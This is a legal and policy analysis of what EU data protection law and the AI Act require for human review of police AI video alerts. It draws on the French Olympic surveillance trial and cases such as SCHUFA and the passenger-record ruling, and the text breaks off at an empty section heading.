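# Human review of police AI alerts: what EU law requires and whether high alert volumes defeat it

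## How an alert reaches the police and which laws apply

Police forces and transport operators in Europe own far more cameras than their staff can watch. The French national railway, SNCF, has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen people watching the screens, according to *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), a report by the Comité d'évaluation, which French law set up to evaluate a trial of AI video analysis. Software can do part of the watching by scanning the video for things on a list, such as a person in a tunnel, an unattended bag or a face that resembles one on a watchlist. When it finds one, it sends a message, called an alert, to a control room. A person, called the reviewer, checks the alert and either dismisses it or passes it on.

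Three EU laws apply to this arrangement. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most handling of personal data, the Law Enforcement Directive (LED) covers the police's handling of it, and the AI Act covers AI systems. All three rely on human involvement to protect against machine error.

### From camera to patrol

The French trial took place under a law of 19 May 2023, passed for the Paris Olympics, which let SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP, the Paris police and the city of Cannes run detection software on existing or temporary cameras at large events. Between April and December 2024 they used it at 33 events, with about 800 cameras in total. The law set an end date of 31 March 2025, but according to a Sénat record, article 35 of a bill on the 2030 Winter Games provides for an extension. Deputies adopted the bill, the Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi relatif à l'organisation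 des jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques* (2026), on 3 February 2026.

One alert in the trial concerned a person who had walked into a railway tunnel closed to the public. Several people had shaped that alert before any reviewer saw it. SNCF chose the cameras, up to 300 at a time out of 11,000 in the stations of the Paris region, and left out stations that no security team could reach in time. Staff then calibrated the software under the supervision of an Interior Ministry official. For each camera, they drew the zones the software should watch and set the thresholds at which it would send an alert. One threshold for crowding was more than ten people at a density of over five per square metre. After calibration, the prefect, the state's local representative, had to authorise the software's use for each event, for a month at most. SNCF's reviewers could not change any of these decisions. Some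 asked for the power to switch off cameras that kept sending false alerts, but the trial's rules did not allow it.

Raising the alert threshold means fewer wasted checks but more missed incidents. *AI4Citizens Use Case Description and Analysis*, from UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute, examines a Norwegian research system called PACA, whose developers chose to accept more false alerts to miss fewer real incidents. French operators often did the opposite. The RATP set its threshold for sudden crowd movements so high that it received no such alerts during the Olympics. Either choice can be defended, but reviewers don't make it themselves and may not know what it was.

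The SNCF reviewer's screen gave only the camera, date, time and type of event for each alert. The software did not mark the part of the picture that had triggered the alert, so the reviewer had to look for it, which the Comité d'évaluation found was not always easy. The RATP would have liked such a marking, but SNCF did not want one because it preferred its staff to read the picture without the software's influence. PACA's screen, by contrast, highlights the relevant region and gives the event's place, time and duration, with a confidence score from 0 to 100%. It also covers people with solid silhouettes, which protects their privacy but leaves the reviewer to judge an outline. PACA is still a research project, so nobody yet knows how well police reviewers would work with it on an ordinary shift.

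French control rooms call the next step *levée de doute*, the removal of doubt. SNCF's reviewers checked alerts on their usual video system and could call up any of the 11,000 cameras, including neighbouring ones that the software was not analysing. At the RATP, reviewers sat in a separate room, kept 24 hours of recordings, and worked in pairs when they were unsure. They could not send anyone themselves. If an alert looked real, they told the security command post which camera it came from and the type of event, and the post decided whether to intervene. Cannes had to put municipal police officers at the screen, one per shift during the film festival, because the rules barred the civilian staff who normally watch the city's cameras from doing this work.

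In the tunnel case, the reviewer saw the intruder on live video and asked for a team from SNCF's own security service, and the incident ended in a formal offence report. In another case, a software alert led a reviewer to spot someone on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord. The reviewer alerted station security, station staff passed the information to the national police, and the police arrested the person further on. At the Cannes Christmas market, officers responded to a weapon alert and found a blunt katana that somebody had won at a fairground stall. Unlike the reviewer, officers on the spot see the person or object directly, but whether they stop or detain anyone may depend on what the control room has told them.

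Arrests after an alert were very rare in the trial. The RATP drew up no offence report and the Cannes police arrested no one. Oddly, the tunnel report names the reviewer but does not mention the software. The Comité d'évaluation accepts this because a human observed the offence. A human did observe it, but a defence lawyer or judge who reads the file has no way of learning that software directed the reviewer to that camera at that moment.

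### Three kinds of alert

The French software looked for events, but alerts from other systems have different implications for the person concerned. A behaviour-detection alert means that something in the picture fits the description of an event, whoever is involved. A facial recognition alert means that a face resembles one on a watchlist, so it points to a particular individual. An alert from automated record matching, such as comparing airline passenger data with police databases, means that a traveller's details match those of someone the authorities are looking for or fit a set of criteria.

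The reviewer's task depends on the type of alert. A reviewer can often check an intrusion alert by looking at the tunnel. To check a face match, the reviewer has to compare two images that may show different people, since the live image alone doesn't show who the person is. For a record match, the reviewer may have only the records that produced the alert.

People disagree about how separate behaviour detection is from identification. In a 2024 NDTV report, Katia Roux of Amnesty International France said that adding facial recognition to such software is "simply a configuration choice". Matthias Houllier, a co-founder of Wintics, which supplied the software in Paris, said in the same report that his algorithms contained no method of identifying people. The French law banned facial recognition and any use of biometric data in the trial. But a reviewer who has received an alert can still follow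 a person by eye from one camera to the next. The Comité d'évaluation considered this lawful but noted that others dispute this.

### Which law governs whom

Which data protection law applies depends on who handles the data and for what purpose. Article 2 of the GDPR excludes the work of "competent authorities", chiefly the police, when they prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute crime or protect the public against threats to its security. The LED governs that work. Because the LED is a directive, each member state writes it into national law, and France put it in Title III of its data protection act of 1978. A 2023 committee record of the Assemblée nationale shows the government adapting the French rules on video surveillance to both the GDPR and the LED, since the same kind of camera can fall under either.

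The law that applies to an alert can therefore change as it moves from a shop to the police. The shop is processing personal data under the GDPR both when its software flags a customer and when it hands the images to the police. Once officers use those images to investigate a theft, the LED applies to what they do. The shop's processing can be unlawful even if the police's is not. The French data protection regulator, CNIL, found that Veesion's software, which detects suspicious gestures in shops, did not comply with the GDPR. In June 2024 a judge of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, rejected the company's urgent challenge. Legislators have since taken up a bill on such software, and its rapporteur in the Assemblée nationale proposed a complete rewrite that would carry over the guarantees of the Olympic trial.

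It is harder to tell whether the GDPR or the LED applies to transport operators. The LED also covers bodies that national law gives public powers to fight crime, and a railway with its own security force may be one of them for some of its work. French legislators avoided the problem for the trial by stating in the 2023 law that the GDPR applied, and the Comité d'évaluation assessed every operator against it, including the Paris police. The trial's stated aim was the physical safety of people at events. A country that described the same control room as a crime-prevention tool could reasonably have placed it under the LED.

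Neither law gives general permission to run such software. CNIL's *Caméras augmentées sur la voie publique* (2024) gives the example of a town that wants its street cameras to detect fly-tipping. The town may not do this without a specific legal text, however carefully its staff check the alerts.

The AI Act applies in addition to data protection law and regulates the AI system and its use. It places duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service. A deployer uses it. A police force can be both. Drawing on interviews from two German research projects, Brandner and Louban (2024), in *Human(s) in the loop(s)*, found police forces that were developing their own AI as well as buying and customising systems made by others. The heaviest duties apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, many of which are used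 in law enforcement.

Whether a bag or intrusion detector belongs in that class is debatable. The Comité d'évaluation thought the French system probably did not, because it only improved the result of a completed human activity. That reading is generous, since the software sends its alert before the reviewer has looked. The question has limited practical effect for now, because the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems have been postponed. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment postponing them has been in force since 27 July 2026, and AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* gives the new date as 2 December 2027. Until then, the rules that bind a reviewer's employer come mostly from data protection law and national statutes.

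The laws also use different terms for the human role. The GDPR and the LED use "human intervention", which concerns a decision about one person, while the AI Act uses "human oversight", which concerns the system while it runs. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which carries the amended text, describes people who can understand, override and stop the system. The word "meaningful", which commentators often attach to both terms, comes from regulators' guidance on when human intervention counts. The French law of 2023 instead provided that alerts could not by themselves be the basis for any decision about an individual or any act of prosecution.

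These phrases may describe different employees. A reviewer at a screen may be well placed to intervene in an individual case but know almost nothing about how the system works. Brandner and Louban saw a similar gap in German investigations, where detectives often did not understand the software, while data analysts did not know the case well enough to judge what an error would mean.

### Right and wrong alerts

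Any check on alerts has to deal with four possible outcomes. The table uses the tunnel as its example.

| | The software sends an alert | The software sends no alert |
|---|---|---|
| **A person is in the tunnel** | True positive | False negative (a missed event) |
| **The tunnel is empty** | False positive (a false alert) | True negative |

Sensitivity is the share of real events that trigger an alert, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do. The base rate is the share of all cases the software examines that are real events. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and it can be low even for good software if the event is rare enough.

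A reviewer sees only the events the software flags. To find the events it missed, somebody has to watch the same video without the software and compare the results, and the Comité d'évaluation found that the French operators seldom did this. We can therefore learn a fair amount about precision from their figures, but very little about sensitivity.

Even a true positive may not require action. If the software reports a maintenance worker on the tracks, the alert is correct, but nobody needs to respond. For the Olympics, the RATP recorded 1,569 true positives and 516 false positives for intrusions, abandoned objects and crowding combined, and its reviewers referred 14 cases to the command post. (Elsewhere the Comité d'évaluation gives 62 referrals, without stating the period.) Most of the alerts the reviewers dismissed were therefore technically correct. The RATP attributes the gap between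 true positives and referrals to the many security teams already in its stations.

So the reviewer must decide whether the software is right about what is in the picture and whether that justifies sending someone. Police staff seem willing to take on such checks. In *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement*, Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed investigators at a British agency who wanted people to validate the output of any AI tool, and one complained that current tools produce "a lot of false positives". But reviewers also need time and information, and an RATP reviewer who dismisses alerts all day must still recognise the rare one that matters. What does the human check have to achieve to protect the person on the camera, and can a reviewer achieve it when alerts arrive fast?

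## When human involvement counts under data protection law

EU data protection law prohibits certain decisions about people if a machine makes them alone, but it does not require a person to check every alert. The prohibition is in Article 22 of the GDPR for most organisations and in Article 11 of the LED for the police. A reviewer's check can take a decision outside the prohibition only if the reviewer really influences the outcome. If the check is a formality, the decision still counts as solely automated, even though a person approved it.

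### The two prohibitions

Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) read this right as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains. Three conditions must all be met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and its effect on the person is legal or similarly significant.

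Article 11 of the LED requires each member state to enact a similar prohibition. The two articles differ mainly in their exceptions.

| | GDPR, Article 22 | LED, Article 11 |
|---|---|---|
| **Effect on the person** | Legal, or similarly significant | Adverse legal effect, or a significant effect |
| **Exceptions** | A contract that makes the decision necessary, explicit consent, or a law with suitable safeguards | Only a law with appropriate safeguards |
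| **Minimum safeguards** | Human intervention, and a chance to give one's view and contest the decision | Human intervention |
| **Sensitive data** | Only with explicit consent or for a substantial public interest laid down in law, and with safeguards | Only with suitable safeguards |

The police therefore cannot rely on a person's consent. A force could let software decide alone only if a law allowed it and gave the person at least a right to human intervention. France's law for its Olympic trial instead prohibited any decision about an individual based on an alert alone.

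Sensitive data include biometric data that identify someone, so a solely automated decision based on a face match is harder to justify than one based on a crowd-density reading. Article 11 also bans profiling that leads to discrimination based on sensitive data. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, behaviour or movements.

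Human intervention has two functions in these articles. Before a decision takes effect, it can mean that the decision is not solely automated, so the prohibition does not apply. Afterwards, it is a safeguard for people already affected by a lawful automated decision. This later review helps someone who was refused a loan more than someone detained by police, because it cannot undo the detention. For police alerts, nearly all the protection therefore has to come from the earlier check.

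### Which alerts amount to a decision

The GDPR does not define "decision". The CJEU read the word broadly, partly because, under the regulation's preamble, a decision "may include a measure". The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) applied this reading to software that picks tax returns for checking in its *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). In its view, any choice a system makes that has consequences for an individual is a decision, but the prohibition covers only those with serious enough consequences.

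Picking out a tax return for a manual check has no legal effect in itself, because it does not change the taxpayer's legal position. A routine check that takes some time and effort does not normally affect anyone significantly either. The authority took a stricter view of consequences that last a long time, recur or carry over into other settings, and of anything that makes serious consequences more likely. Its example of a drastic consequence was officials visiting someone's home unannounced only because software had picked that person out. It also warned that sharing data on flagged people with other authorities, which may then act on it, quickly has a significant effect on those people.

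An alert that a reviewer dismisses within a minute has no such consequence for the person on camera, who never hears of it. An alert may have one if the operator files it under the person's name or sends it to another force. The unannounced home visit is a fair comparison for a police stop, since in both cases officials turn up because of what software found. The authority also considers what a type of decision could do to people, not only what happened in one case, so a force could not defend its system just by pointing to the people whom officers quickly let go.

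Some alerts fall outside all this. An alert about a suitcase evaluates no one, at least until somebody traces the owner.

### When a score is already the decision

The SCHUFA case concerned credit scoring, but its reasoning matters for policing. SCHUFA scores how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to lenders. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman whom the judgment calls OQ. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

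The data protection commissioner of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

The Court held that it could, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The term "decision" was broad enough to cover a calculated probability, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling. The effect on the person was harder to establish, because the lender decides whether to refuse the loan. The Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused in almost all cases when the score was insufficient. It concluded that the score played a determining role and that calculating it significantly affected OQ.

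The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA's calculation would fall outside Article 22. OQ could not demand an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have made no decision. The lender might have to explain the score to her but could not, because lenders generally do not know how the agency calculates its scores.

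According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the first time the CJEU had interpreted Article 22. The judgment allows a credit score of this kind only under one of the exceptions, and a national law authorising it must contain real safeguards. These include sound statistical methods, steps to reduce errors and prevent discrimination, and rights to human intervention and to challenge the result. But the Court did not examine how the lender's staff had handled OQ's application, so the judgment offers no test for a good human check.

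### The officer who always makes the arrest

A police force might argue that Article 11 can never apply to its alerts, because an officer always makes the arrest and so no arrest is solely automated.

In the SCHUFA case, lenders refused the loans, but the Court still treated the credit score as a decision because the lenders nearly always followed it. If officers stopped almost everyone whom a facial recognition system matched to a watchlist, then by the Court's reasoning the match would play the determining role and the officers would merely be acting on it.

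The force could reply that an alert has no legal effect alone and only prompts a reviewer to look, much as the tax software prompts an official to read a return. This is a good answer for the behaviour-detection alerts in the French trial. Reviewers at the RATP referred only 14 of 2,085 Olympic alerts (0.7%) to the command post, so an alert hardly determined what happened to anybody. The reply is much weaker if staff act on nearly every alert. SCHUFA's score had no legal effect of its own either, but it came under Article 22 because of how lenders used it.

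So the force cannot show that its human review counts just by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. It has to know how often its staff act on alerts and what they check first. A high rate does not prove that the review is meaningless, because careful reviewers of a very accurate system would also act on most alerts. But those reviewers should be able to show what they checked in each case and which alerts they rejected.

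The timing of the check also matters. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens places human intervention between the automated decision and its consequences. If a stop is serious enough to count under Article 11, for instance because armed officers surround the person, someone has to compare the face with the watchlist photo before the officers move in. A comparison made once the person has been stopped comes too late to take the decision outside that article. A brief question on a station platform may well fall below the threshold. Whether the officer has legal grounds for an arrest is a separate matter under national criminal procedure.

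Applying SCHUFA to police alerts is an inference, because the CJEU decided the case under the GDPR, on facts in which lenders followed the score almost every time, and did not say how often would be enough. The gap in protection that worried the Court is smaller when a single police force runs the software, reviews the alerts and makes the stop, because the person can put all questions to the same authority. The gap widens again when a shop or railway runs the software and passes alerts to the police, who may know no more about the system than the lender in SCHUFA knew about the score. On balance, it is wrong to say that Article 11 never applies, but it will not apply to most behaviour-detection alerts that a reviewer properly checks.

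### What makes human involvement meaningful

The EU's data protection regulators set the test for human involvement in guidelines known as WP251, which they adopted in 2017 and revised in February 2018. An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and its oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The person reviewing a decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and must consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the computer's results without any actual influence on them does not count as human involvement.

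The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tried to turn this into practical guidance. It published a draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), for consultation in March 2025 and the final version in July. Its press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), confirms that the guidance covers Article 11 of the LED as well as Article 22 of the GDPR, so it is relevant to Dutch police forces as well as to banks and employers. The guidance does not settle what counts as a "decision" or a "significant" effect. *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), the authority's summary of the consultation, reports that respondents had asked for clarity on both and on the document's legal status. The authority describes the guidance as a practical tool, and the draft states that it is not a checklist.

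The draft states that the less time a reviewer has for a decision, the less meaningful the intervention is. The authority set no minimum, because the right amount of time depends on the context, and it accepted that a decision with smaller consequences may need less. It asks organisations how long their reviewers usually take, how many cases they assess in a day and whether they have a quota. As one example, it cites Wagner's 2019 research on moderators who reviewed posts flagged by an algorithm on a large social network. They typically had a few seconds for each post, and Wagner concluded that their presence suggested human agency where there was very little.

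Working through a long queue of alerts in a control room can resemble that job. Still, the refusal to name a minimum review time is sensible, because a reviewer may need three seconds to see that a pigeon set off an intruder alert and several minutes to compare two blurred faces. But without a minimum, a supervisory authority has no simple figure to enforce, and an operator can always claim that its reviewers had enough time.

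About two weeks after the final guidance, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warned in *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025 (2025-007107)* (2025), the annexes to a letter to the Dutch tax office, that a decision may still count as "solely automated" if time pressure or an unclear system hampers the employee involved. The tax office had more than 100 selection tools in use and reported human intervention for over three-quarters of them. The authority did not accept that as enough and told the office to assess whether the intervention was meaningful. A police force that reports that a human checks every alert should expect the same response.

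Human review loses its function if it becomes a habit with no influence on the outcome, which can happen even when reviewers have plenty of time. The draft proposes several ways to interrupt the habit. An organisation can vary how it presents results, add control questions, or give reviewers some cases to decide without the software. It can also mix in people whom the software did not select, so that reviewers can't assume that everything on the screen deserves suspicion. In a control room, that would mean showing some ordinary scenes among the alerts, which would take up some of the reviewers' already limited time.

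The draft also considers when the person enters the process. People have more influence if software gives them information and they then reach their own conclusion. If they only check a finished result, the software has already largely shaped the decision, especially when nobody can tell how it reached that result. Alert reviewers are usually in this weaker position, though the draft accepts that a thorough human analysis at the end can still be meaningful. The draft's reasoning about timing gives some support to SNCF's wish that the software not mark the picture.

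A formal right to overrule the software does not give staff enough authority if they are afraid to use it. The draft gives the example of Polish employment offices, where a handbook told staff that the system recorded every change they made to a jobseeker's profile. A trainer had warned them against corrections "because the Ministry will check it", and they seldom made any. French reviewers could dismiss any alert they judged to be false, which is the authority that matters most for the person on camera. But control-room staff are under pressure to pass alerts on, because dismissing a real attack will lead to an inquiry, while passing on a false alert will probably have no consequences for the reviewer.

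The requirement to consider all relevant data gives reviewers a practical advantage over the software, if the organisation lets them use it. In the draft's example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and a reviewer sees that the worker had a dentist's appointment. SNCF's reviewers could similarly call up other cameras. A reviewer who sees only a cropped face and a match score has no such advantage. Reviewers also need to know roughly how the software reaches its results, or they would have to redo the whole assessment to judge them.

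The final guidance kept these themes. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) lists requirements including appropriate timing, manageable workloads, real authority to override the system, and monitoring of how often reviewers disagree with it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, takes a similar position. EDPS (2025) defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, and EDPS (2026) offers those institutions a checklist for assessing themselves, though not for proving compliance.

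### Symbolic review in court and in new legislation

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal has applied the distinction between real and symbolic review to Uber. The company had deactivated several drivers' accounts over alleged fraud and maintained that its employees had reviewed the cases. A district court accepted this in 2021, but on 4 April 2023 the appeal court found that the employees' involvement in the decisions had been little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied. The courts disagreed about whether Uber had shown that this involvement mattered.

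The appeal court ruled the same day on Ola, another ride-hailing company. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites the Ola and Uber rulings on what counts as a significant effect. Drivers lost work and income, or faced serious accusations that could lead to a report to the regulator or the loss of a taxi licence. The succession of decisions, each with financial consequences, also mattered. An accusation that software generates and a company passes to a regulator is similar to an alert that a shop passes to the police.

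According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, an Austrian administrative court held that an organisation must train and instruct its reviewers so that they do not adopt an algorithm's results uncritically. None of these rulings involved police alerts, and a judge would have to allow for how quickly some security decisions must be made. But the rulings suggest that the organisation has to show what its reviewers contributed.

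The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Under its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act contains a parallel test for law enforcement, and ministers may make regulations on which cases do or don't count as meaningful involvement. The Act also loosens the old prohibition on solely automated decisions, so the definition now often determines whether people get safeguards rather than whether the decision is allowed. It doesn't set a minimum time for human involvement either.

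In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would set out when an organisation may take solely automated decisions, instead of beginning with a right not to be subject to them. It would also make clear that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it. The European Parliament and the Council must both agree to the proposal, which is separate from the AI Act amendment already in force. The proposal would matter more to banks than to control rooms, which rarely have a contract with the people they film, and it would not change Article 11 of the LED.

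### Five wrong matches in six

Even if Article 11 does not apply to an alert, the quality of the review can decide whether the whole system is lawful. This follows from the CJEU's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a judgment on passenger name records, the data airlines collect when people book flights. An EU directive requires airlines to send these records to a national passenger information unit. Before the flight arrives or departs, the unit's software checks every passenger against databases and preset criteria, even if nothing suggests that the passenger is involved in crime. As with the shop and the police, the GDPR covers the airline's part and the LED covers the unit's.

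The Court had unusually good figures on errors from a European Commission review. In 2018 and 2019, human checks found that at least five out of six people identified by the automated comparison were wrong matches, so its precision was at most about 17%. The figure combines database matches with matches to the criteria, so it does not show which caused more errors. It also does not show how many dangerous travellers the software missed.

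The Court used these figures to assess whether the system was proportionate. It had already found that the system seriously interfered with privacy and data protection, because the monitoring was continuous and covered people under no suspicion. Fighting terrorism and serious crime could justify even this interference, provided that the system was a suitable means and went no further than strictly necessary. The Court accepted that the system was less suitable because it was wrong about most of the people it picked out, but did not think these errors made it unsuitable, since the software had helped to identify some passengers who did present a risk.

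The Court also held that, given the number of false positives, the system's suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of the later check by a person. The directive already required staff to review every positive match individually by non-automated means, as European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* explains, but the judgment made the directive's validity depend partly on how well they do it.

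The Court also said that proper functioning requires member states to lay down clear and precise rules to guide the review. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* quotes the Court's demand for "objective review criteria" that staff can use to verify a match. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), this is meant to prevent discriminatory results and to keep false matches from reaching the authorities, where they would put travellers under suspicion of serious crimes. Units must also document the reviews so that they can monitor themselves. The result of the human review takes precedence over the automated one. At the end of the administrative procedure, the people concerned must be able to decide with full knowledge of the facts whether to go to court.

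An objective criterion for an intrusion alert is easy to write, such as whether a person is visibly inside the zone that staff drew on the picture. A criterion for a fight or a "suspicious" movement is harder to write, and two reviewers might apply it differently. Criteria for a face match would have to specify which features to compare and what to do if the image is too poor. A control room that only tells staff to pass on whatever looks real would fall short of what the Court asked of passenger information units.

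The judgment interprets one directive, so it does not bind control rooms directly, but its reasoning rests on fundamental rights and proportionality, which apply to police surveillance generally. The work also differs, because passenger units check records, often before the plane lands, while a control room may have to decide before somebody reaches the tracks.

In *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*, the campaign group EDRi objected that the Court had approved error-prone automated suspicion on condition that someone reviews it manually. EDRi doubted that police databases could meet the Court's requirement that they be non-discriminatory, because discriminatory policing can shape them. This is also a serious problem for the reviewer, who can confirm that a name matches an entry in a biased database but may have no way of knowing whether the person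 should have been listed.

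## What the EU AI Act requires for police systems

The AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. Most behaviour detection is probably not in that class, so the requirement would not cover how a control room reviews its intrusion or fight alerts. Facial recognition at a distance is high-risk, and the Act adds specific safeguards against acting on a false match.

### Is behaviour detection high-risk?

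Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a stand-alone AI system high-risk. Points 1 and 6 matter most for alerts. Point 1 covers biometrics: remote biometric identification (chiefly facial recognition at a distance), sorting people by sensitive characteristics such as ethnic origin, and emotion recognition. Point 6 covers five police uses: assessing whether someone may become a victim of crime, lie detection, evaluating the reliability of evidence, assessing whether someone may offend or reoffend, and profiling people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime. The list is exhaustive, so a system that fits none of its entries is not high-risk under Annex III, regardless of how many people it films.

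No entry mentions software that watches for fights or intrusions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) generally put such software outside the high-risk class because it does not identify anyone and only indicates whether something unlawful may be happening. The examples include software that detects running, raised arms, a fighting stance or a posture that suggests someone is holding a weapon, as well as detectors for weapons, suspicious parcels and gunshots. On this reading, the tunnel, bag and weapon alerts in the French trial would fall outside the class.

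Emotion recognition is high-risk, however, and can look very similar to gesture detection. The European Commission gives the example of police body cameras that flag an "aggressive posture" from a person's gait, movements and face to assess whether they are likely to fight. It treats this as emotion recognition because the software infers anger. The Act's definition covers intentions as well as emotions, and its concept of biometric data is broader than the GDPR's because the data need not be capable of identifying anyone. Software can detect a visible gesture without counting as emotion recognition, unless it uses the gesture to infer what the person feels or intends. The same pose could therefore trigger both a "fighting stance" alert, which is not emotion recognition, and an "aggressive posture" alert, which is.

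The table sets out where the draft places the systems closest to police alerts.

| What the software does | Position in the Commission's draft |
|---|---|
| Detects weapons, suspicious parcels or gunshots | Not high-risk |
| Detects running, raised arms or a fighting stance | Generally not high-risk |
| Detects people on railway tracks with thermal cameras | Not remote biometric identification |
| Follows a suspect across cameras by clothing and body outline | Not remote biometric identification |
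| Flags an aggressive posture or an angry crowd | High-risk, as emotion recognition |
| Decides when or where to send emergency services, including police | High-risk, under point 5 of Annex III |
| Compares faces from ceiling cameras with a watchlist | High-risk, unless the Act prohibits the use altogether |

How a system is classified depends largely on the purpose its provider states, which gives providers a reason to describe their products as detecting movement rather than aggression. Market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, can reassess a system and penalise a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. They should check what the reviewer sees on screen, because if an alert reads "aggression", the software has inferred a person's state of mind, even if the sales documents describe it differently.

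Behaviour detection could also fall into the high-risk class if it counts as profiling. The European Commission's draft says profiling requires an evaluation of someone's personal characteristics, with some element of prediction, assessment or judgement. Its list implies that spotting a single movement is not enough, even though behaviour detection seems to fit the legal definition because it uses images of people and reacts to what they do. Software that followed one passenger over a week of journeys and flagged them as a likely pickpocket would be profiling. The draft also says the police entries mainly concern systems that are applied directly to people or can materially influence decisions. This is the weakest part of its reasoning, because an alert that sends officers to someone on a platform can greatly influence what happens to that person.

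Point 6 covers only systems used by law enforcement authorities or on their behalf. As under the LED, this can include systems used by a railway's security force, but not those a shop uses to look for thieves on its own account. The biometric entries apply to any user.

All this could change, because the Commission does not appear to have adopted final guidelines by early December. It published the draft on 19 May 2026 and invited comments until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026) reports that the deadline was extended to 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year, but SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) finds no formal timetable. Even final guidelines would not bind the courts. The European Commission's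 *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) accepts that only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Why adding a reviewer does not change the class

A provider whose system falls under Annex III can sometimes exempt it under Article 6(3). The system must do one of four limited jobs: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of a completed human activity, detect patterns in past decisions or deviations from them, or prepare for an assessment. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, without needing an authority's prior approval, but must document its reasons and register the system.

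The Comité d'évaluation considered that the French software only improved a completed human activity. That view is hard to maintain under the European Commission's draft, which requires that a person has already reached a result and that the software refines it without materially changing it. The French system probably falls outside the high-risk rules anyway, but only because Annex III does not list intrusion detection.

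An alert would not easily count as preparation either. The draft's example of a preparatory tool gives an official the relevant legal provisions without analysing the case. The exemption no longer applies once software produces a specific recommendation or evaluation, and a message that someone on platform 4 resembles a wanted person is such an evaluation.

An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk and cannot use the exemption, however minor its task. Providers also cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts that look harmless, because authorities must assess the parts together if their combined output materially influences a decision about someone.

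Human review alone does not exempt a system from the high-risk duties either. As the European Commission explains, human involvement does not change a system's purpose, and the Act requires oversight because a system is high-risk. A police force may therefore have to meet every high-risk duty in the AI Act even if its review is good enough to avoid data protection law's prohibition on solely automated decisions.

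### What Article 14 requires of the provider

Article 14(1) requires the provider to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. Under Article 14(2), this oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. One fairly foreseeable example of misuse is a tired reviewer confirming every face match to clear the queue.

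The third paragraph requires measures that suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them into the product or specify them for the deployer to carry out. For example, a screen that shows two faces side by side at full resolution would be built in, while the deployer would implement a staffing level or a limit on continuous screen time.

The fourth paragraph, in the text that the European Commission publishes, lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to:

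- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it safely to a halt

To understand the software's limits, a reviewer of face matches would need to know roughly how many matches turn out to be wrong, and which lighting and camera angles give the worst results. To interpret a match correctly, the reviewer would need to know that a similarity score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that the two images show the same person.

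Reviewers ordinarily override the system by dismissing an alert. Stopping the system is a separate power, which the French reviewers lacked when they asked to switch off cameras that kept sending false alerts. If their system had been high-risk, the provider would have had to supply a way to interrupt it. That might not have solved their problem, because Article 14 does not clearly require anything more selective than a button that stops the whole system, and using one would be a drastic response to one badly placed camera.

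These duties fall mainly on the provider and concern the system as delivered to the deployer. They do not directly regulate how officers use it afterwards. A police force that develops its own software also takes on the provider's duties.

### What the police force must add

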